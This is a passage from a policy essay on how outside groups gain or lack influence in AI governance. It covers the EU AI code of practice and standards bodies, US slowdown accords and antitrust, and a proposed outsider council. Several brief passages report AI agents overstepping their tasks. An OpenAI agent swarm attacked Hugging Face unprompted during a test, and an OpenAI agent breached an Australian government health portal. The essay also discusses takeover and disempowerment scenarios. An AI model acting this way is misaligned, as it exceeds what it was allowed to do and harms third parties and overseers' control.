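The second draft divided risks into those that developers had to assess and those they could merely consider. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft asked for its removal in confidential papers to national governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to the optional list. The campaigners also compared what the drafts required on copyright:

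| Subject | Before the third draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional |
| Copyright in datasets from other companies | Carry out due diligence | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibit them | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

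Civil society groups objected strongly. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers harm to fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), participants added that independent assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in three of the working groups, complained that developers could now keep most information about their data and models to themselves.

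Some companies were dissatisfied too. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, welcomed parts of the third draft in its comments, *EU AI Act*. It argued that the compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers, but those risks stayed in.

The discrimination clause is the best-documented case of influence on the code, because two companies asked for a specific change and it appeared in the next draft. But the drafters may have had a legal reason for the change. They seem to have understood the Act's test as whether a risk comes from the unusual capabilities of the most powerful models, and to have thought that risks to human rights mostly don't. The Commission was also under pressure from the American government and had begun to favour lighter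 regulation. And since the two companies also sent these papers to national governments, ordinary lobbying may have mattered more than the special workshops.

The record for outsiders is thinner. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but also required developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the final draft contained important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said, in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, that developers had "obtained important concessions".

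Benifei was speaking about what legislators had secured. The charities wanted much the same thing, so it is hard to separate the effect of their seats from that of pressure from Parliament. Nobody seems to have compared all the written submissions with the successive drafts to see whose requests succeeded.

### Who could afford to leave

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, blame some in the EU for measuring the code's success by whether big American companies signed it. If the code needed their signatures to look credible, the companies could ask for changes in return. Nemitz and Oueslati also say that a few of the companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end. Neither is a neutral observer, since Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works for a group that wanted a strong code. But a civil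 society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission didn't want to give the companies everything, only enough to get them to sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underrating its own power, because it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way of judging compliance. Meta refused to sign, but most other leading developers signed.

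Civil society groups could also leave, as Reporters Without Borders did. Others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, though one representative worried that they were helping to "rubber stamp" it. If losing a developer made the code useless for a fifth of the market, while losing a charity led to a critical press release, the Commission would concede much more to keep the developer, even if it agreed with the charity.

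Since then, the companies that signed the code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it consistently. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, dealt with safety measures and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These discussions could settle what vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts" mean in practice, but a charity can't join them by signing the code.

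### The committee writing standards for the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants or assess students. Much of the detail behind these general rules will come from JTC 21, a committee that two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Once the Commission has approved one of the committee's standards and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the matching part of the law. So the committee's decision about how to test recruitment software for bias could affect many job applicants who have never heard of it.

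CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who claimed to be involved, or whose colleagues had described them as involved.

| Type of member | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
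| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership, and the Commission put the real total at more than 200. The method could easily overcount consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a labour ministry official does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias between types of member.

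The European Commission addressed the count in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It has no official figures, but it cited a questionnaire that the committee had sent to its experts in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

The Commission's count contradicts Corporate Europe Observatory's less than it seems to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 45 percent of people came from outside corporations and consultancies. The Commission didn't give a separate figure for civil society or say how many people answered, and the full results are on a platform that the public can't access. An "independent" expert may also have companies as clients. Both counts are compatible with a committee in which people from charities and unions are a small minority.

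### Seats without votes

Four organisations have a right to take part in standard-setting on behalf of people whom standards affect. They represent consumers (ANEC), workers (the European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). The EU partly funds them, with average yearly grants of about €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants cover work on all kinds of standards, not just those on AI.

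None of the four can vote, but they can argue in the working groups, where members draft by consensus. SBS leads the group preparing the standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a group on making the process more inclusive. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work. Other civil society groups take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children.

National delegations cast the votes after consulting committees at home. A multinational that pays the fees can join the committee in each country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Two of the British national committee's 89 members came from civil society.

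Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Delegation heads must present the position their national committee has agreed, so Microsoft didn't have three votes, but its staff had a good chance to influence those positions. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said participation had increased but that its effect would become clear only after the votes.

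### A standard the big companies didn't get

In one dispute, large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. Someone from Microsoft had edited this standard and was also editing the corresponding European work. But the standard treats risk as risk to an organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard, a company could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own opportunities and profit.

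The argument held up work on quality management for more than a year. The members eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also assessed the standard and ruled that it didn't meet the Act's requirements.

The big companies clearly failed to get what they wanted here, but it is uncertain how much the outsiders contributed. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, and they may have helped in this case. The Commission's role is easier to document. Its officials attend JTC 21 only as observers, but the Commission, unlike observers at the climate talks, can refuse to approve the finished standard. Committee members therefore have a strong reason to listen to its officials.

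Secrecy makes it harder to trace anyone else's influence. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, members can't reveal who else took part or whom they work for, except with consent or where official minutes include this. The organisations also keep working documents from the public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission replied that publishing preparatory documents would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee would exclude the companies whose expertise the committee needs.

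In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged the efforts to include more people but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting with Commission staff before 16 June.

Anyone from a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment on a draft during the public enquiry without joining a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. But by then the committee has chosen its approach, and commenters who couldn't see its earlier arguments may not know which clauses were compromises.

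Two academics, Yeung and Shaw, have proposed taking the most politically disputed standards away from private bodies. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they recommend that the Commission take charge of these rules itself, as "common specifications". That would make a public authority answerable for the choices, but it wouldn't guarantee outsiders much influence, as the code of practice shows. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do this.

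### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum to advise both the Commission and a board of national governments. The Commission appointed 174 members in June 2026 from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Five public agencies and standards organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, have permanent places. Members serve for two years, elect two co-chairs and vote on their own rules of procedure.

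Members of the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum don't vote on the rules for AI. They give opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and neither has to follow the advice. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to *The Advisory Forum* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A good report could at least record advice that the Commission ignored.

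*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or 21 percent. ECNL treats these as the groups that promote rights and the public interest. Non-profit status is a rough guide, because trade associations can also be non-profit, and a university researcher who works on discrimination might not be counted. ECNL itself has a seat on the Forum.

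Its complaint about timing is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. Meanwhile, it worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI, and the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus, a law that postponed the high-risk rules. The Forum couldn't advise on any of this because it didn't meet until 19 June 2026. In April, 35 organisations and researchers had asked the AI Office to hurry, according to ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). Some of them could still lobby on their own, but they lacked the formal place that the Act had promised.

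The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts at the same time. These experts can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Forum has no comparable power, so the affected groups mostly have to wait for a request.

### The United Nations and California

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but their reports can't prescribe policy. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules spread the seats widely, but a Kenyan computer scientist on the panel wouldn't represent Kenyan content moderators, who couldn't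 remove her if she ignored them.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can discuss AI. The General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Civil society groups can speak there, but the meeting doesn't write binding rules, so their influence could appear only later, if a national law or treaty adopted one of their ideas. By then it would be difficult to trace.

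State senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, and it was signed in September 2026. In the original version, the attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage.

The public gets a seat on a "multistakeholder" certifier only if legislation reserves places on its board for particular groups and lets them act when they object. Even then, developers can choose their certifier, so consumers on the board of one that demands six months of testing can't stop a developer in a hurry from going to another that accepts two. The certificate also gives developers a defence in court against people who might sue, so those people have more at stake in the certifier's standards than most members of the public. The law is too new for anyone to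 have measured its effect on safety or on injured people's claims.

### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and civil society. Its board was to have equal numbers of directors from companies and from other organisations, a larger formal share for outsiders than any of the European bodies offer. But the Partnership made recommendations that its member companies were free to ignore.

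Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. Access Now wanted a ban on uses of facial recognition that allow mass surveillance, a position the Partnership had not taken.

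This was one member's judgement, and other non-profits stayed. They may have valued meeting engineers they would never otherwise have met, or seen changes that Access Now missed. Leaving let Access Now stop lending its name to work it considered ineffective, but its departure doesn't appear to have made any company change a product.

The Partnership has produced more specific guidance since then. In 2023 it published a framework for AI-generated images, audio and video, whose first supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. Its recommendations include telling audiences when content is synthetic. Later that year the Partnership published guidance on releasing large AI models safely, with stricter recommendations for more capable models.

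Supporters of the synthetic media framework have also published case studies of how they apply it. These are more informative than a list of members because they describe actual decisions, such as how to label an altered video. But the organisations are writing about themselves and can choose cases that make them look good. Nobody seems to have tested whether supporters label more content than similar companies outside the framework, or whether the non-profits' involvement made the recommendations stricter.

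## Outsider seats in agreements to slow or coordinate AI development

The Partnership on AI advises companies on how to release their models, but it has never limited how fast they build new ones. In 2026 several leading developers said they wanted to slow down, provided their rivals did too. The motives for such a deal would be mixed, as they were for the weedkiller pact. The public might be safer while companies tested their models, and each company would have less reason to fear that a rival would release a better one.

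### Four documents and who is missing from them

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A day later the letter had over 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories accepted that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a prisoner's dilemma.

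The letter says that "industry, government, and society at large" may need the option of buying time (quoted in Reece, 2026). The public had no part in writing it, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

A broader group might have asked for more. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories also chose themselves, so they don't speak for the public any more than the employees do.

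On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. An incident in July also worried him. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

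Under his plan, each company would first let outside evaluators work within it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

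Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. But none of his three steps gives customers or workers a seat. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

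On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

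The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text says it may make sense to turn the promises into law later. Outsiders and smaller developers would therefore have good reason to want a seat at these meetings, but the accord doesn't give them one.

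A few days later Trump created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days. This gives those groups roughly the power of notice and comment over the government's report, but not over what the companies agree among themselves.

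After a summit in late September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

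In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

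This arrangement includes no other countries. VOA also reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. Nothing the two governments have announced would oblige either to warn Australia about another such breach.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Of Amodei's three steps, the evaluators have moved fastest. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

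| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public |
| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first.

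METR's team has desks, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can complain publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

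These are much better terms than observers get at the climate talks. They also go beyond METR's earlier role. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says METR hadn't meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

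Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic also chose the six people. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

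The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. That is a reason to have several evaluators with different funders, though it wouldn't prove that METR has softened a finding.

An evaluator such as METR can find out whether Anthropic tests its models as it promised. However well it does this, its job doesn't include checking whether Anthropic and its rivals have used a joint delay to keep prices up, and it doesn't represent the people who would pay those prices.

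### What competition authorities have said

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a deal to build AI more slowly could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and existing protection for joint research would cover it only partly.

Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites a European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier, while AI developers would say that an agreement to slow down made AI safer. But in both cases rivals agree not to offer something better, and customers can't easily tell why.

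Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. The industry may be asking for more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

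Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk to them.

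Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy would probably cover a warning that an agent had escaped from a test, but the Mondaq article points out that it doesn't necessarily cover an agreement on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

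Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July, when the article appeared. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a slowdown needed special protection.

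In a private antitrust suit filed on 18 September, outsiders accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of agreeing to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026). The suit may well fail, but a broad antitrust exemption could prevent anyone from bringing one. The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to such immunity in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that the industry keeps asking for solutions that free it from ordinary law.

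So an antitrust waiver might remove one of the few powers that outsiders have now. In return, Congress could make the waiver conditional on a body where outsiders have real votes. When it suspended the antitrust laws for the New Deal codes, it gave consumers only an advisory board.

### A council of nine

In a hypothetical arrangement, developers keep their exemption only while a nine-member council approves what they agree. Five members come from developers, two come from governments and two are outsiders. One outsider represents customers, and the other represents people whom AI could harm even if they never use it, such as patients in a hospital that a cyberattack might shut down.

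| Rule for approving an agreement | What five united developers still need |
|---|---|
| Five votes | Nothing |
| Six votes | One government or one outsider |
| Seven votes | Two of the other four, such as both governments |
| Eight votes | Three of the other four, so at least one outsider |
| A majority within each group | Both governments and both outsiders |

If a proposal needs six votes to pass, the developers would probably seek support from whichever government most wanted their data centres. The outsiders' votes are certain to matter only if the threshold is at least eight. If each group must agree, either outsider can block a proposal.

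Giving each outsider a veto blocks more harmful proposals than requiring only one outsider's consent, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose the other seven members support a proposal, and each outsider independently misjudges one proposal in five. If both outsiders must agree, 64 percent of good proposals pass and 4 percent of harmful ones do. If only one must agree, those figures rise to 96 percent and 36 percent.

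The better rule depends on which mistake is worse. If the outsiders wrongly block a clause on prices, the developers have to keep competing, which does little damage. But wrongly blocking a six-month test of a dangerous model could let the model go on sale the following week. The council could therefore require both outsiders' consent for clauses on prices, access and hiring, but give them no veto over safety terms.

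Price clauses are the easiest to recognise. Access clauses, which determine who may use a model or join the group, can be useful. For instance, Anthropic has restricted a model that finds security weaknesses to members of a consortium. But *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can meet it.

Hiring clauses would keep companies from recruiting each other's staff or limit pay. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a lawsuit over such agreements for $415 million. A hiring pact could also make AI less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He finds that this makes other companies more interested in those practices, but it wouldn't work if researchers couldn't change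 companies.

### Review and delayed publication

For safety terms, the outsiders would see the draft and the evidence before the vote. They could send objections, and the council would have to reply with reasons. After a fixed delay, the outsiders could publish their objections and the council's reply, with redactions under rules like METR's.

Delaying when outsiders can publish gives companies time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it, and could let negotiators change their minds in private. But the delay has to be short. Suppose a testing rule is stricter than safety requires and earns the developers $200 million a month by keeping smaller rivals out. Exposure would end the rule and cost them $900 million in fines and lost customers. They would lose money overall if outsiders could publish after three months, when the rule had earned $600 million, but would still profit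 if outsiders had to wait six months, when it had earned $1.2 billion.

A safety rule can therefore have the same effect as a price clause without mentioning prices. So either outsider should be able to claim that a safety term belongs on the veto list. An arbitrator could decide within two weeks, and the term would stay in force until then. The arbitrator would need the power to strike out the term, which the panel that ruled against ICANN over .org lacked.

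Regular review with published reasons seems safer than having every safety term expire after six months unless at least one outsider agrees to renew it. Automatic expiry would catch delays that go on long after the tests are finished, while regular review lets some bad terms last longer. But at the error rate above, both outsiders would wrongly reject a good term 4 percent of the time, so it would have only about a 66 percent chance of surviving ten renewals.

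### Customers, secrets and emergencies

Many customers will want faster development, and they may have good reason to. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. If a slowdown delays AI's discovery of a cure for another disease by a year, some patients will die in that year. A customers' representative who votes against the slowdown would be doing her job.

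The other outsider might want the delay to be twice as long. The two outsiders can't settle this disagreement, but they can put the harms of both a longer and a shorter delay on the record. Their disagreement is also a good argument against giving outsiders a veto over safety terms, because a patients' delegate could use the veto to stop a test that protects people who aren't patients.

Developers will also worry about leaks. Rivals could copy a training method, and criminals could use a description of a model's weaknesses. Outsiders don't need to know a model's architecture to judge a clause about prices or pay, but they would sometimes need technical details to judge safety terms, because what a company regards as a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. In those cases they could send a technical adviser bound by a confidentiality agreement and rely on her conclusions.

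This requires trust, and the adviser could leak too. But the council already seats five competitors, who have much more use for one another's secrets than a charity does. Secrecy is a better reason to limit what everyone on the council sees than to exclude outsiders. Competition lawyers give similar advice in the Mondaq article, which recommends that companies limit how much sensitive information they exchange and keep making their own decisions.

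In an emergency, such as AI agents attacking hospitals, waiting two weeks for written objections could be dangerous. The developers and one government could adopt a safety measure at once and let the outsiders review it later. They might misuse this exception to avoid consultation, so emergency measures should end after 30 days unless the council approves them through the normal procedure.

A careful group of developers may also fall behind a careless one. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the stakes, both players may prefer to pause but each fear that the other will cheat, or the one behind may sprint when the leader pauses. Inspectors can help when both want to pause, by showing each that the other has stopped, but they can't help much if one player is determined to overtake.

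Amodei compares a limit on how fast AI improves itself to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express article replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would therefore have to be inside to check such a limit. American companies could admit them, but nothing the American and Chinese governments have announced would put inspectors in each other's laboratories.

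### Choosing the two outsiders

Every method of choosing the representatives has a flaw. Developers would pick convenient allies, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did. A president could appoint friends. An open election would attract bulk enrolment and few voters, as ICANN found. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules, but his company also has a commercial interest in those rules.

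Consumer groups, unions and groups of people at risk could nominate candidates for the outsider seats, except for any group that takes money from AI companies. A lottery would then choose from the nominees, so developers couldn't know whom to court until the names were public. Members would serve a single four-year term, so they wouldn't need to please anyone to keep the job. A levy on developers, at a rate they couldn't reduce, could pay for an economist and a security expert.

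A lottery may choose someone who is bad at the work, and funded staff would only partly make up for that. Including people abroad would also be difficult. If an American law set up the council, Congress would have little reason to give one of only two outsider seats to Australians, even though agents from American companies can reach Australians' health data as easily as Americans'.

### What stands behind the seat

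Even a well-chosen outsider needs someone who can make the developers respect her vote. An ILO workers' delegate can rely on the threat of a strike, but that threat weakens if machines can do the strikers' jobs. In the example of the ten-day strike, the threat could win up to €300,000 in concessions. If AI could do nine-tenths of the strikers' work, the strike would cost the employer a tenth as much, and the threat could win up to €30,000.

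*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, applies this reasoning to whole societies. Companies treat people well partly because they need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions can prosper without serving people. Oil states show how this might work, since a government funded by oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers.

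Kulveit and his co-authors describe how people could lose influence without any AI rebelling. Each company replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, and each government uses AI because it is cheaper or because rival states use it. These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws, and a government that taxes those companies instead of wages has more reason to listen to them. People may keep the right to vote, sue or sit on a council but lose the means to make anyone take those rights seriously.

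Critics, including the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson, doubt that people would lose control this way if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Owners of capital don't need to work to have influence. They could ask their own AI advisers whether a company or law was starting to harm their interests, and act on the answer. Pensioners already have a lot of political power without jobs, because they vote.

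These are good replies to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but they help outsiders less. Most people own little capital, so they could still have weak seats if power follows ownership. Votes are a better answer, since they don't depend on wealth or work. But governments extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies and broad taxation, and it is unclear how well voting rights would survive without that need.

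For now, outsiders have some leverage because developers still need things from other people. If an exemption expired every two years, companies would have to return to Congress to renew it, and voters could object to how they had used it. Developers also need land and electricity for data centres, and local communities can sometimes refuse to provide them. Neither source of pressure depends on the objectors' labour, but a government that no longer feared its voters could override both.

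This gives outsiders a reason to ask for seats early, while they still have something to withhold. American politicians who expected to lose office created consumer advocates for a similar reason. A seat on an AI council would be less likely to be abolished, as the seats of ICANN's elected directors were, if abolishing it also ended the developers' exemption.

The employees who signed the letter in July probably have more leverage over AI companies than any other workers, because the companies still need them to build the models. They warn in the letter that leading companies may be close to automating AI research. If so, these employees could lose much of their leverage before most other workers do.
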